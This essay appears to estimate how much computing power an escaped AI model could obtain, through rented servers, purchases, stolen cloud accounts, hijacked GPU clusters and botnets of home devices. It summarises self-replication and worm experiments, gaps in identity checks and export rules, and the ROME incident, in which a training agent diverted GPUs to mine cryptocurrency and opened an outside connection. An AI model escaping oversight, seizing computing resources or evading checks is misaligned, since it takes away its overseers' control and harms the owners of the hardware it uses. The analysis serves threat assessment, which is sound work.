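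Both figures are totals for all the criminals covered by the reports, not forecasts of what a newcomer could take, and a newcomer would compete with those criminals for victims. Losses are also larger than criminals' income, because police and banks recover some of the money and criminals pay others to launder it. However, many victims never report the crime, which lowers the totals. One percent of the ransomware total seems a more realistic income for a single successful operation, though a new group would still have to get away with a good deal of crime to earn it. That money would rent 11 servers, enough for about 1,400 copies.

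### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute tested some of these abilities separately in 2025. Its *RepliBench* benchmark divides autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining the weights, obtaining resources, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to them. It covers these with 86 tasks in 20 groups. The Institute ran the agents in a sandbox and, where it could, simulated outside services such as cloud companies and payment processors.

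The models were good at the parts of obtaining resources that have a well-defined interface. They navigated compute providers' websites, chose machines of a suitable size and handled cryptocurrency transactions. One task required them to sign up for an Amazon cloud account, with simulated email and text-message verification. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money.

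The models failed completely at the identity check, which required an agent to get past a simple "know your customer" (KYC) system by presenting a photograph and a matching identity document. Banks use this kind of check to confirm who a customer is. The AI Security Institute concluded that models would face serious barriers in the ordinary financial system without human help. It also expected them to improve quickly, because better image generators had come out after the tests.

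The best model had a better-than-even chance of success on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. This measure is generous because it gives the model ten attempts at a task and requires only one success, while a real provider might well close the account after the first failure. However, some models noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped parts that seemed unethical, so the scores may understate what a determined model could do.

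The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, puts the success rate on its self-replication tests at 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. According to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, models improved on tasks such as obtaining computing resources and passing identity checks. Within the year, then, they had begun to overcome the clearest failure in the original results.

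The AI Security Institute stressed that the improvement appeared only in controlled, simplified environments. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute judged models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources. That judgment is a year old and predates every leading model of late 2026. Identity checks stopped the models of early 2025, but I would not rely on them to stop a current frontier model.

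### Identity checks and the law

No general US law requires a cloud company to find out who its customers are. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make US providers of rented computing verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post from a company that sells identity checks, describes the rule as still unfinished in spring 2026 and says that providers would have a year to comply once it became final. The rule would cover only foreign customers, so a provider would first have to establish whether a customer was foreign.

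Customer checks have spread faster through chip rules than through cloud rules. By January 2026, the department had made them a condition of some export licenses for advanced AI chips, according to VOVE ID. A foreign datacenter operator that wants these chips may therefore have to check its customers even where local law doesn't require it.

Renting computing power used to fall outside US export controls. In 2009 and again in 2014, the Commerce Department took the view that selling computing time over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company in a country that could not import a chip could therefore still rent one abroad. On November 19, 2026, a new rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this gap. Under the rule's main condition, described in Morrison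 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a datacenter that provides more than 12 million points of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit applies worldwide and counts linked datacenters together.

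An H100 counts for about 15,800 points, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight. The 17 B200 servers that $1 million a month would rent total less than half the threshold. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on whether a human is behind the account, so an escaped model posing as a small American or European firm would not trigger it.

The indirect effect may matter more, because a datacenter operator now has to know enough about its customers to show that it stays under the limit. Nvidia has gone further than the law. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that smaller cloud companies must give Nvidia a list of their customers and the capacity each one needs before they receive any chips. These lists let Nvidia see customers across many providers, which no single provider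 can do, though they don't verify who those customers are.

### Quotas, payment and supply

Providers look at more than identity. Large cloud companies usually limit how many accelerators a new account can use, and staff may review a request for more. These limits exist mainly to prevent unpaid bills, but they restrict any customer without a history. Smaller providers' policies vary much more.

Longer contracts are cheaper per hour, but providers typically want 25% of the money in advance for terms of three months or more, according to SemiAnalysis. At the March 2026 rate of $2.35 per accelerator-hour, a year's contract for one server of eight H100s comes to about $165,000, of which the customer must pay $41,000 before it can run anything. An escaped model would lose that deposit if the provider closed the account.

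For part of 2026, little computing power was available to rent at any price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that capacity without a long contract had sold out for every type of accelerator, and that customers who had such capacity would not give it up. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. The shortage of H100s without a contract lasted from February until at least April. Even with plenty of money, a model that escaped in those months might have found very few machines to rent.

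By December the evidence was less clear. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said AI startups were quietly trying to sublet machines. SpaceX cut its rents for Nvidia's newest generation from $15.50 to about $11, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. But the implied B200 price was still rising in the last week of November, and CFi.CN found rents broadly stable apart from one small drop after the new export rule. It seems that a customer could get hardware more easily than in spring but would pay more for the best of it.

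The capacity available from sellers who ask few questions is much smaller than the whole market, but nobody publishes a total. Open marketplaces, where many owners list spare machines, give some idea of scale. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* counted 98 types of card across two marketplaces on November 14, 2026. Among the types with at least 80 GB of memory, the GB10 had 5 offers and two versions of the RTX PRO 6000 had 14 and 15. If 10 offers per type were typical, the two sites together would have about a thousand at a time, many of them for gaming cards that can't hold even the small model. This is a rough guess, because one offer can include several cards, machines already rented out don't appear, and listings don't show how carefully sellers check customers.

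On that evidence, a model could probably run hundreds or low thousands of copies of the small reference model on such marketplaces. The large model needs eight linked H200s or their equivalent, which a seller of single cards doesn't have.

### Buying servers

A model that owned its servers would not lose them if a provider closed its account, but buying takes more money upfront and involves more people than renting.

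Sellers give different prices for a server with eight H100s. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) gives $200,000 to $320,000, and Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* gives $400,000 or more. The lower range seems to leave out the rest of the server, because it is exactly eight times GMI Cloud's price for one H100, $25,000 to $40,000. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) also lists a single H100 at $25,000 to $35,000, excluding the server. About $400,000 is the safer assumption for a complete server.

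The delivery times they give differ even more, with GMI Cloud saying 6 to 12 months and Fluence two to three weeks. GMI Cloud rents out accelerators, so it benefits if buying looks slow. The two companies could also be describing different purchases, since a distributor may have a single server in stock while an order for a whole datacenter has to wait.

Eight H100s rented at $2.95 an hour each cost $17,200 a month, so buying a $400,000 server costs as much as almost two years of rent, before electricity. The newest chips recover their cost faster. Cloud companies recoup the price of a B200 in about nine months at current rents, according to CFi.CN. Renting would be better for an AI likely to run for a few months, and buying for one likely to run for years, if it could keep the machines from being found.

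Powering a single server is inconvenient but feasible. Nvidia rates its eight-H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, roughly what eight average American homes use. The electricity costs less than $1,000 a month at ordinary industrial rates, but the server needs heavy wiring and strong cooling, and it is very loud. Nine servers, enough to run one instance of the very large model, would draw about 92 kilowatts, which a small commercial building or rented datacenter space could supply.

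An AI that bought its own hardware would need people to sign for deliveries, bolt 130-kilogram machines into racks and replace failed power supplies, whether or not they knew who they were working for. Buying more hardware would therefore take more people, unlike renting more. Any of these people could reveal the operation, and each site would have an owner, an address and an electricity bill that could help someone trace it.

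### What smuggling shows

Chip smuggling is the closest thing to a test of whether large quantities of hardware can be hidden. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but buyers there have continued to get them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000, enough to fill 17,500 eight-chip servers.

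Experts can't say within a factor of ten how many chips went missing, which suggests that nobody is tracking them closely. Individual cases also surface late and by accident. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported on Chinese filings that linked a site in Shanghai to a rack of 72 GB300 accelerators that had been collateral for a $14 million loan. At the B200's rate of 64 copies for every four accelerators, the rack could run more than 1,100 copies of the large model.

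An escaped model could not rely on the same channels. The smugglers worked for large companies with money, premises and a government that had no wish to stop them. Enforcement has also tightened. Unless the buyer is headquartered in the US, the November rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which the department considers likely transit points. The smuggling figures show that export enforcement missed tens of thousands of chips, probably more, but they are not evidence that a buyer without a government's backing could collect even a hundredth of them.

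### Could anyone block the purchases?

In an online forum debate among safety researchers, one participant considered rogue agents that get money from crime and then pay for computing power in the normal way. The participant thought it would be hard to stop the crime but relatively easy to stop the payments, and argued that such an operation would become easier to detect as its workforce grew.

The reply was that a ban would have to cover everyone who buys or rents a machine with eight H100s. These machines are ordinary business equipment. Universities, startups and hobbyists order them, many sellers ask few questions, and large numbers of accelerators are already spread around the world with no record of their location. Another participant said they had rented three of these servers the week before with no identity check. This is only an anecdote, but those 24 accelerators are a third of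 what the very large model would need to run one instance.

The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. The participant who thought it might be quite hard to shut down every rogue operation also thought their scale could certainly be limited, and did not expect rogue agents to get as much as 5% of the world's accelerators. This participant thought governments and companies could keep the agents away from most of the supply, and that the agents' position would get worse as controls on new chips improved.

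The disagreement is mostly about size. An order for 17 B200 servers, costing a million dollars a month and running about 2,200 copies of the large model, would be ordinary for an AI startup. I don't see how the checks in force in December 2026 would reliably catch it, provided the model or a human helper could open the accounts. An order for thousands of servers would be harder to hide, since few providers could fill it, they would want a deposit and a contract, and Nvidia would see the customer's name on a list. Buying computing power stops being anonymous somewhere between those two sizes, probably in the hundreds of servers.

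## Stolen cloud accounts and compromised servers

An escaped model would pay no rent for a stolen server, and a stolen cloud account would come with an identity and payment history that the model lacks. How many copies it could run depends on what it stole. Stolen access to a commercial AI service wouldn't let it run any, because the thief can only send requests to that company's model. Most ordinary cloud servers have no accelerators and can run small models slowly at best. Only servers with accelerators can run the large reference model at a useful speed, and data on past crimes includes the fewest firm numbers for these servers.

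### Stolen access to AI services

Security companies call the theft of paid access to AI models "LLMjacking", after large language models (LLMs). Sysdig, a cloud security company, reported in 2024 that one attack had cost its victim $30,000 in three hours. It also estimated that a thief making heavy use of Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day, though nobody is known to have received a bill that large.

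The thefts have since become a business. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that stole access to AI servers and resold it. Decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions from the campaign between December 2025 and January 2026. According to Business Standard (August 2026), the security company CrowdStrike reported that gaining access to AI models made up 16% of the attack techniques observed from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

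An escaped model could use stolen access to get extra work done, for example by handing difficult tasks to a stronger model. But every request would pass through the provider's computers, where the provider could inspect it or cut it off. The same would be true if the stolen access were to the escaped model itself, because those copies would be running inside the lab it had left.

The AI could resell access to the stolen accounts and use the money to rent servers. If it could charge a tenth of the list price (a guess), access worth $100,000 a day would bring in $10,000 a day. At December 2026 prices, that is enough to rent five B200 servers, which could run about 640 copies of the large model at 32 tokens per second each. The income would stop when the victim noticed the bill.

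### What cloud miners have taken

Cryptocurrency miners leave a better record of how much computing power criminals can steal. Mining takes an enormous amount of computation, and Microsoft notes that it isn't profitable in the cloud for anyone who pays for the machines, so cloud miners use stolen computing power. A 2022 report from Google's security team, cited in ADMIN Magazine's *Cryptominers Target Cloud Infrastructure*, found mining in 65% of compromised cloud accounts.

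The largest case by number of machines came to light in Ukraine. According to The Hacker News (2024), a suspect took over 1,500 accounts at a large American company and used them to create more than a million virtual computers. A virtual computer is a share of a physical machine that works like a whole one for the customer. The activity began in 2021 or earlier, and the cloud provider reported it to Europol, the EU's police agency, in January 2023.

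A smaller case suggests that even a million computers might not provide a large amount of AI capacity. In February 2024 an attacker started almost 6,000 virtual machines in one customer's account within minutes, at an estimated cost of just over $2,000 a day, according to an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance. That is about 1.4 cents per machine per hour. A cloud machine at that price typically has around 1 GB of memory, while the small reference model needs 27 GB for its weights alone. All 6,000 machines together cost about as much per day as one server with eight B200s.

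If the million machines in the Ukrainian case had been equally small and all run at once, they would have cost about $333,000 a day, or more than $120 million a year. The provider would probably have noticed a loss of that size well before 2023, so the million is more likely the total number that the suspect created and discarded over time.

Some of the longest thefts have also been small in any given month. In 2025, Ukrainian police arrested another man, whom they accused of mining on more than 5,000 hosting accounts since 2018. ThaiCERT's *Ukrainian Authorities Arrest Hacker for Hijacking Over 5,000 Hosting Accounts* (2025) puts the damage at $4.5 million. That averages about $1,760 a day over seven years.

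The worst single attacks cost far more per day. Google's 2022 report, as quoted in ADMIN Magazine, warned that bills can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars within days. For example, a $300,000 bill over three days would average $100,000 a day.

The table shows how much hardware the same money would rent. The lower H100 count assumes Google's list price of $11.06 an hour, and the higher one assumes the market price of $2.95. Stolen accounts are mostly with large cloud companies, so the lower count is usually more accurate. The last column assumes B200 servers rented at the market price, with 128 copies on each.

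| Case | Cost per day | H100s for the same money | Copies of the large model, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 6,000 small machines, 2024 | $2,000 | 8 to 28 | 140 |
| 5,000 hosting accounts, 2018 to 2025 | $1,760 | 7 to 25 | 120 |
| $300,000 in three days (illustration) | $100,000 | 380 to 1,400 | 7,000 |
| A million small machines running at once (upper bound) | $333,000 | 1,300 to 4,700 | 23,000 |

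All of these figures are converted from sums of money. The machines the miners actually used could have run few or no copies of the large model, because most had no accelerators. Few ordinary servers have the 500 GB of memory that the weights need. If one did, and could read that memory at 300 GB per second, about a tenth of an H100's rate, it could run one copy at 19 tokens per second at most, because each token requires reading 16 GB. Mixture-of-experts models usually run far below this ceiling. Batching would help less than on an accelerator, because ordinary processors have much less spare arithmetic capacity.

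In two reported cases, thieves who mined cryptocurrency on stolen cloud capacity earned a little under two cents for each dollar on the victim's bill. TeamTNT, a mining group, earned about $8,100 from capacity that cost its victims more than $430,000, according to Sysdig figures that ADMIN Magazine reports. Tom's Hardware's *$45,000 AWS Crypto-Mining Hack Generates $800 of Monero* describes a 2021 case in which the miner earned about $800 and the victim was billed $45,000.

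A stolen machine that can run the escaped model is worth much more to it for running copies than for mining. TeamTNT's $8,100 would rent a B200 server for about four and a half days. Mining makes more sense on ordinary servers, which can't run the model, but it earns about two cents per dollar of stolen capacity. At that rate, paying for one B200 server would take about $2.8 million of stolen capacity a month.

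### Stolen accelerators

Miners have also taken over GPUs, the hardware an AI would need. TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials* reports that in early November 2025, Amazon's engineers detected thieves using customers' accounts to start groups of GPU-heavy machines. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), published the same month, describes a campaign against AI clusters running Ray, a free program that spreads AI work across many computers. The attackers particularly sought clusters with A100s, each of which can run ten copies of the small reference model.

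Lumelsky and Elbaz, of Oligo Security, also counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when they first reported the problem in March 2024. An exposed server hasn't necessarily been compromised, and some are decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. Many of the real ones belong to startups, research labs and AI projects in the cloud, the kinds of owners most likely to have accelerators.

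The survey counts servers, not accelerators, so any estimate of the available AI capacity requires guesses. If one exposed server in a hundred has an accelerator with 80 GB of memory, and a thief takes a tenth of those servers, the thief has 230 accelerators, enough for 2,300 copies of the small model. If one exposed server in a thousand has eight linked H200s or B200s, a tenth of those would be 23 servers, enough for between 740 and 2,900 copies of the large model at around 30 tokens per second. Each of these guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A thief also couldn't rely on machines whose owners were using them.

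The campaign may have been running since September 2024, about 14 months before Oligo found it. GitLab, a code-hosting site the attackers relied on, removed their account on November 5, but by November 10 they were operating from GitHub. Lumelsky and Elbaz also saw several criminal groups fighting over the same machines and shutting down each other's programs. An escaped model would have to compete with both these groups and the machines' owners for the easiest targets.

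### Models that copied themselves

Humans planned all of these thefts, although Lumelsky and Elbaz found signs that the Ray attackers had used AI to write some of their code. Several experiments have tested whether a model can get a copy of itself running on someone else's machine.

The simplest test gives the model access to the machine and checks only whether it can copy itself. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, ran 32 AI systems through ten trials each. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy, with its own weights and agent software, was running and answering requests at the end. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once. As model size rose from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, the success rate rose from 10% to 70%. Most were 2024 models, and the smallest that succeeded can run on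 a personal computer, so copying was no longer much of an obstacle by early 2025.

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research also tested whether an agent could break into its target. In most of their runs, the agent and the target were two isolated environments on the same GPU server. The target ran a web application that the researchers had built with one serious weakness. They gave the agent a single prompt to take control of the target and set up a working copy there, and it then worked without human help.

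The Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 run only on their developers' machines and had no access to their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters.

| Model doing the work | Weights it copied | Success when it didn't refuse | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
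| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |

The rates without refusals are more relevant here, since a model that had already chosen to escape would be unlikely to refuse. The samples are small, so the identical results for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B don't show that the two are equally capable. The improvement over time is much clearer. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of its runs, and GPT-5, from August 2025, never succeeded. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and several stronger models have followed.

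Most of the improvement between the last two Claude models came after the break-in. Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 35 of 36. But Opus 4.5 ended up with a copy that answered requests in only six runs, compared with 29 for Opus 4.6. The small Qwen model also failed in some runs at this stage, getting the weights onto the new machine 27 times but starting the model only 16 times. Getting a model to run on an unfamiliar server was a large part of the difficulty, and ordinary software engineering ability helps most with that part.

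The researchers then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines from different cloud companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It reached the second machine and installed itself, and the new copy went on to the third and then the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. They gave the model two A100s and one H100, which together rent for about $5.65 an hour and could serve roughly 30 copies of it.

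This was a single successful chain, and long chains are unreliable. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of its attempts at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With one try at each hop, it would complete all three about once in a thousand attempts. An agent that could keep trying would succeed far more often, provided its failures didn't alert anyone.

### What the Palisade experiment leaves open

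The targets had no web application firewall, no intrusion detection and no limits on repeated requests. They also stored login details where a real web application seldom would. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He still considered the research valuable, but expected a much less frightening result in a real company with even moderate monitoring.

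For computing power, the hardware the researchers supplied matters even more than the weak defenses. Every target had accelerators with enough memory and enough disk space for the weights, and the prompt told the agent where to find the target. Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small share of servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. They think finding ones that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they didn't test this. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* makes the same point and adds that hardened defenses would stop most attempts immediately.

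Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, nevertheless warned that a rogue AI would soon be able to copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. For the small model, that would require thousands of machines, each with a large accelerator. The rough estimate from exposed Ray servers allows for a few hundred, so Ladish's number is possible but well above what the existing evidence supports. For the large model, thousands of suitable servers would contain tens of thousands of accelerators.

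The critics' other main objection is the size of the weights. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts argue that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, says a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't feasibly replicate itself currently because it needs too many resources.

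This objection is stronger for larger models. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the small model's 27 GB would take about four minutes to move, the large model's 500 GB a little over an hour, and the very large model's 5 TB about 11 hours. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at organizations that run AI, which are also the ones that own accelerators. That reply is reasonable for the first two models, but the very large one would need a group of at least nine linked H100 servers. Far fewer such groups exist, and fewer still could be taken over without the owner noticing. Watkins is probably right about a model of that size, though it could also use hardware that isn't stolen.

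### A worm that searches for its own targets

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by copying itself. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one A100. Unlike the Palisade agents, it began with no knowledge of the network around it, so it had to find the other machines, work out how each was vulnerable and install itself there.

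The test network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. Only 44% of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but the worm spread much further than single attempts would have taken it because its copies kept retrying machines that earlier attempts had failed to take over. This is some evidence that low success rates like those in the later Palisade hops would slow an agent that keeps trying, but not stop it.

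Most of the 20.4 machines would have added no computing power. Only five of the 33 represented machines with GPUs, and a copy on any other machine sent its requests to a GPU elsewhere. To run many trials at once, Guan and colleagues served all the requests from a shared pool of GPUs. They note that this may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker who started with one accelerator. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed itself and started the model in 22 of 32 attempts.

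Together, the two results suggest that if the worm reached the GPU machines as often as the others, it would have taken about three of them and started the model on two. If its model runs about as well as the small reference model, two accelerators could serve around 20 copies, or about one for each infected machine. That ratio depends on 15% of the network having accelerators. If only 1% did, the worm would need to infect about 290 machines to get two accelerators, and all 290 would have to share the 20 copies. A count of infected machines can therefore greatly overstate the computing power available to the model, even more so for home and smart devices.

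As in the Palisade experiment, every machine had at least one planted weakness and the network had no defenses. Guan and colleagues tested whether the agent could reason its way through realistic weaknesses, but not whether it could find the few vulnerable machines in a mostly secure network. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* still called the research a "wake-up call". The hardware the agent needs is also common. Guan and colleagues used A100s and RTX PRO 6000s, and they report that cards in these classes have shipped in the millions over four years.

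### An agent that took its developer's GPUs

In all of these experiments, researchers told the models to spread. The clearest case of an agent taking computing power without such an instruction occurred while Alibaba was training a model called ROME to carry out tasks with software tools. *Let It Flow* (2025), the model's technical report, reports that the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, and that some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

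The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with the training records, each burst matched an episode in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted GPUs from its own training to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a remote connection to a machine outside the company, though neither was part of its tasks.

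ROME didn't move its weights or start any copies of itself. It took accelerators that Alibaba had already assigned to the training run, so it didn't have to find or break into a machine that had them. *Let It Flow* doesn't report how many GPUs ROME diverted or for how long, so the incident doesn't help estimate how much computing power a self-exfiltrated AI could obtain. It is better evidence about motive, because it shows that training an agent to complete tasks can produce one that takes computing power without permission. It also gives some support to O'Reilly's argument about monitoring, because a standard commercial firewall raised the alarm. However, the people who received the alert needed several more incidents to work out that their own model was responsible.

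## Home computers and smart devices

Criminals already control millions of home devices. In 2024 the US Justice Department linked 911 S5, a botnet of Windows computers, to more than 19 million internet addresses. In 2025 Google sued the operators of BADBOX 2.0 over more than 10 million infected Android devices, many of them cheap TV boxes. Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of TV boxes, had more than 2 million devices at its peak, according to *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

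The 2 million devices in the Kimwolf botnet would together match the output of about 40 H100s, so they could run far fewer than 2 million copies of an escaped model. Botnet operators mostly use home devices to flood websites with traffic or to pass other people's traffic through a home connection, and neither job needs a fast chip or much memory. Some device counts are also too high. A home's internet address can change many times, and the total for 911 S5 built up over years, so far fewer than 19 million computers were available at once.

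### A model on 15 TV boxes

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, provides the best measurement of what such devices can do. Zhou and Freeman bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes with 4 GB of memory each, for about $55 apiece (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). They used Gemma4-26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model from Google with 26 billion parameters, about 4 billion of which are active for each token. The model was too large for one box, so each box held a few layers and passed its results to the next.

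The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second. A 20-token sentence takes 51 seconds at that speed, and a sequential job of 1.8 million tokens takes 53 days. A copy of the large reference model, which is far more capable, would finish a job of that length in 16 hours on a full B200 server.

Memory bandwidth explains part of the difference. If the weights were at 4 bits, each token required reading about 2 GB, so the boxes together read about 0.8 GB of useful data per second, roughly 1/4,000 of an H100's rate. As 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026) points out, most of the boxes were also idle at any moment because each had to wait for the one before it. The small reference model is dense and would have to read nearly seven times as much data per token, so it would probably run at about 0.06 tokens per second on the same boxes, or one token every 17 seconds.

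A model small enough for a single cheap device avoids the waiting but can do much less. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a home computer with 4 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the model file took up 768 MB. Saxton gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. The trial lasted only one evening, and better models of that size may exist, but it seems very unlikely that anything like this model could keep a business or a break-in going for weeks.

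爱范儿 also calculates that Kimwolf's 2 million boxes could run about 133,000 copies, at 15 boxes per copy, with a total output equal to that of about 40 H100s. Renting 40 H100s costs $118 an hour, or about $86,000 a month. Buying 2 million boxes would cost $110 million.

The conversion could overstate or understate the botnet's capacity. It implies that an H100 produces about 1,300 tokens per second with this model. A fully loaded H100 could probably do several times better, which would make the botnet equivalent to fewer than 40 H100s. But the model's 26 billion parameters take up only 13 GB at 4 bits, less than 1 GB per box, so a tighter arrangement might need fewer boxes per copy or keep the idle boxes busy with other copies. Neither change would bring a single copy close to datacenter speed.

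### Graphics cards in home computers

Home computers with powerful graphics cards are much more useful. At 4 bits, the small reference model's weights take up about 16 GB, including scaling factors, so in practice it needs a card with 24 GB of memory.

In Valve's monthly hardware survey of people who use its game store, Steam, roughly 2% to 3% of graphics cards in 2025 had at least 24 GB of memory. But people who play games have better hardware than most. Steam has well over 100 million monthly users, while more than a billion computers run Windows. If nearly all the large cards belong to Steam users, only about 0.3% of Windows computers have one. The share in a botnet could be even lower, since old and neglected computers are easier to compromise. Macs with a lot of memory would add a few more suitable computers.

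A high-end gaming card reads its memory at about 1,000 GB per second, half the A100's rate. If it reaches the same fraction of its theoretical maximum speed as the datacenter chips do, it could run one copy of the small model at about 26 tokens per second, or five copies at about 21 each. These figures assume 30,000 tokens of context per copy, at which five copies nearly fill the card's memory.

Many owners switch their computers off at night, and games use the graphics card. If the model keeps running during a game, the game stutters and the owner is likely to notice. A graphics card working at full power is also hot and loud, and can draw more than 300 watts.

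TV boxes are better in this respect because people tend to leave them plugged in and rarely check their performance. Infections on them still don't last indefinitely. 爱范儿 cites research in which internet providers cut infected customers off and told them to clean up their devices. Within 14 days, 92% of infections were gone, compared with 74% without notification.

### One million devices

The average number of copies on a botnet of home computers is

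copies = devices × share with enough memory × share of the day usable × copies per device

A million ordinary home computers, each usable for six hours a day, could run 1,000,000 × 0.003 × 0.25 × 5 = 3,750 copies of the small model. A datacenter server with eight A100s can run 80 copies at a similar speed, so the botnet would match about 47 servers. Renting that many A100s costs about $370,000 a month.

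The table compares this first case with three others. The second assumes that all million machines belong to Steam users and that 2.5% have a large enough card. The third replaces the small reference model with one of 9 billion parameters, which fits on a common 8 GB card. More than half of Steam users have a card at least that large, which by the same reasoning means that about 8% of all Windows computers do. The fourth uses Zhou and Freeman's result and assumes that every TV box is always on.

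| One million devices | Machines running on average | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Equivalent eight-accelerator servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary home computers, small model | 750 | 3,750 | about 21 | 47 (A100) |
| Gaming computers, small model | 6,250 | 31,250 | about 21 | 390 (A100) |
| Ordinary home computers, 9-billion-parameter model | 20,000 | 20,000 | about 20 | 31 (A100) |
| TV boxes, Gemma4-26B-A4B | 1,000,000 | 66,700 | 0.39 | 2.5 (H100) |

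The million TV boxes run the most copies but produce the fewest tokens. The 3,000 suitable machines among a million home computers produce about three times as many tokens in total, even though each is usable for only a quarter of the day, and each copy on them runs more than 50 times as fast as a copy on a TV box. For an AI that wants computing power, finding those machines matters more than the size of the botnet.

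These figures are rough. If only one home computer in a thousand had a suitable graphics card and each was usable for three hours a day, the estimate in the first row would fall to 625 copies, or the equivalent of about eight servers. The usable hours are particularly uncertain, because nobody seems to have measured how long a compromised home computer can run its graphics card at full load before the owner investigates.

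Computers without a suitable graphics card could run a model on their main processors. Memory in an ordinary home computer delivers perhaps 50 GB per second, which limits a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits to about 9 tokens per second. Real speeds would be about half that. A great many computers could run the model this way, though it would take up most of the memory in an 8 GB machine and slow down the owner's other programs.

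### Whether small models can spread by themselves

The estimate above assumes that the AI already controls the million devices. Zhou and Freeman also tested how well models could carry out the steps needed to take them over. They divided replication into four stages: finding a device on the network, gaining control of it, getting a model to run on it, and using it to reach the next one. According to 爱范儿, people tend to underestimate the third stage, where many of the Palisade runs failed. Running a model requires a different combination of software on each kind of device.

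In a test of the third stage, Qwen3.5-9B, a model from Alibaba with 9 billion parameters, had to get another small model, Llama 3.1-8B, running on nine kinds of hardware. These ranged from a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia board for hobbyists, to Macs and a computer with a high-end gaming graphics card. It succeeded on eight. Homes contain a much greater variety of hardware than datacenters do, and a conventional worm can handle only the kinds of device its author prepared for. A model that can work out the setup itself could use more of the devices it finds.

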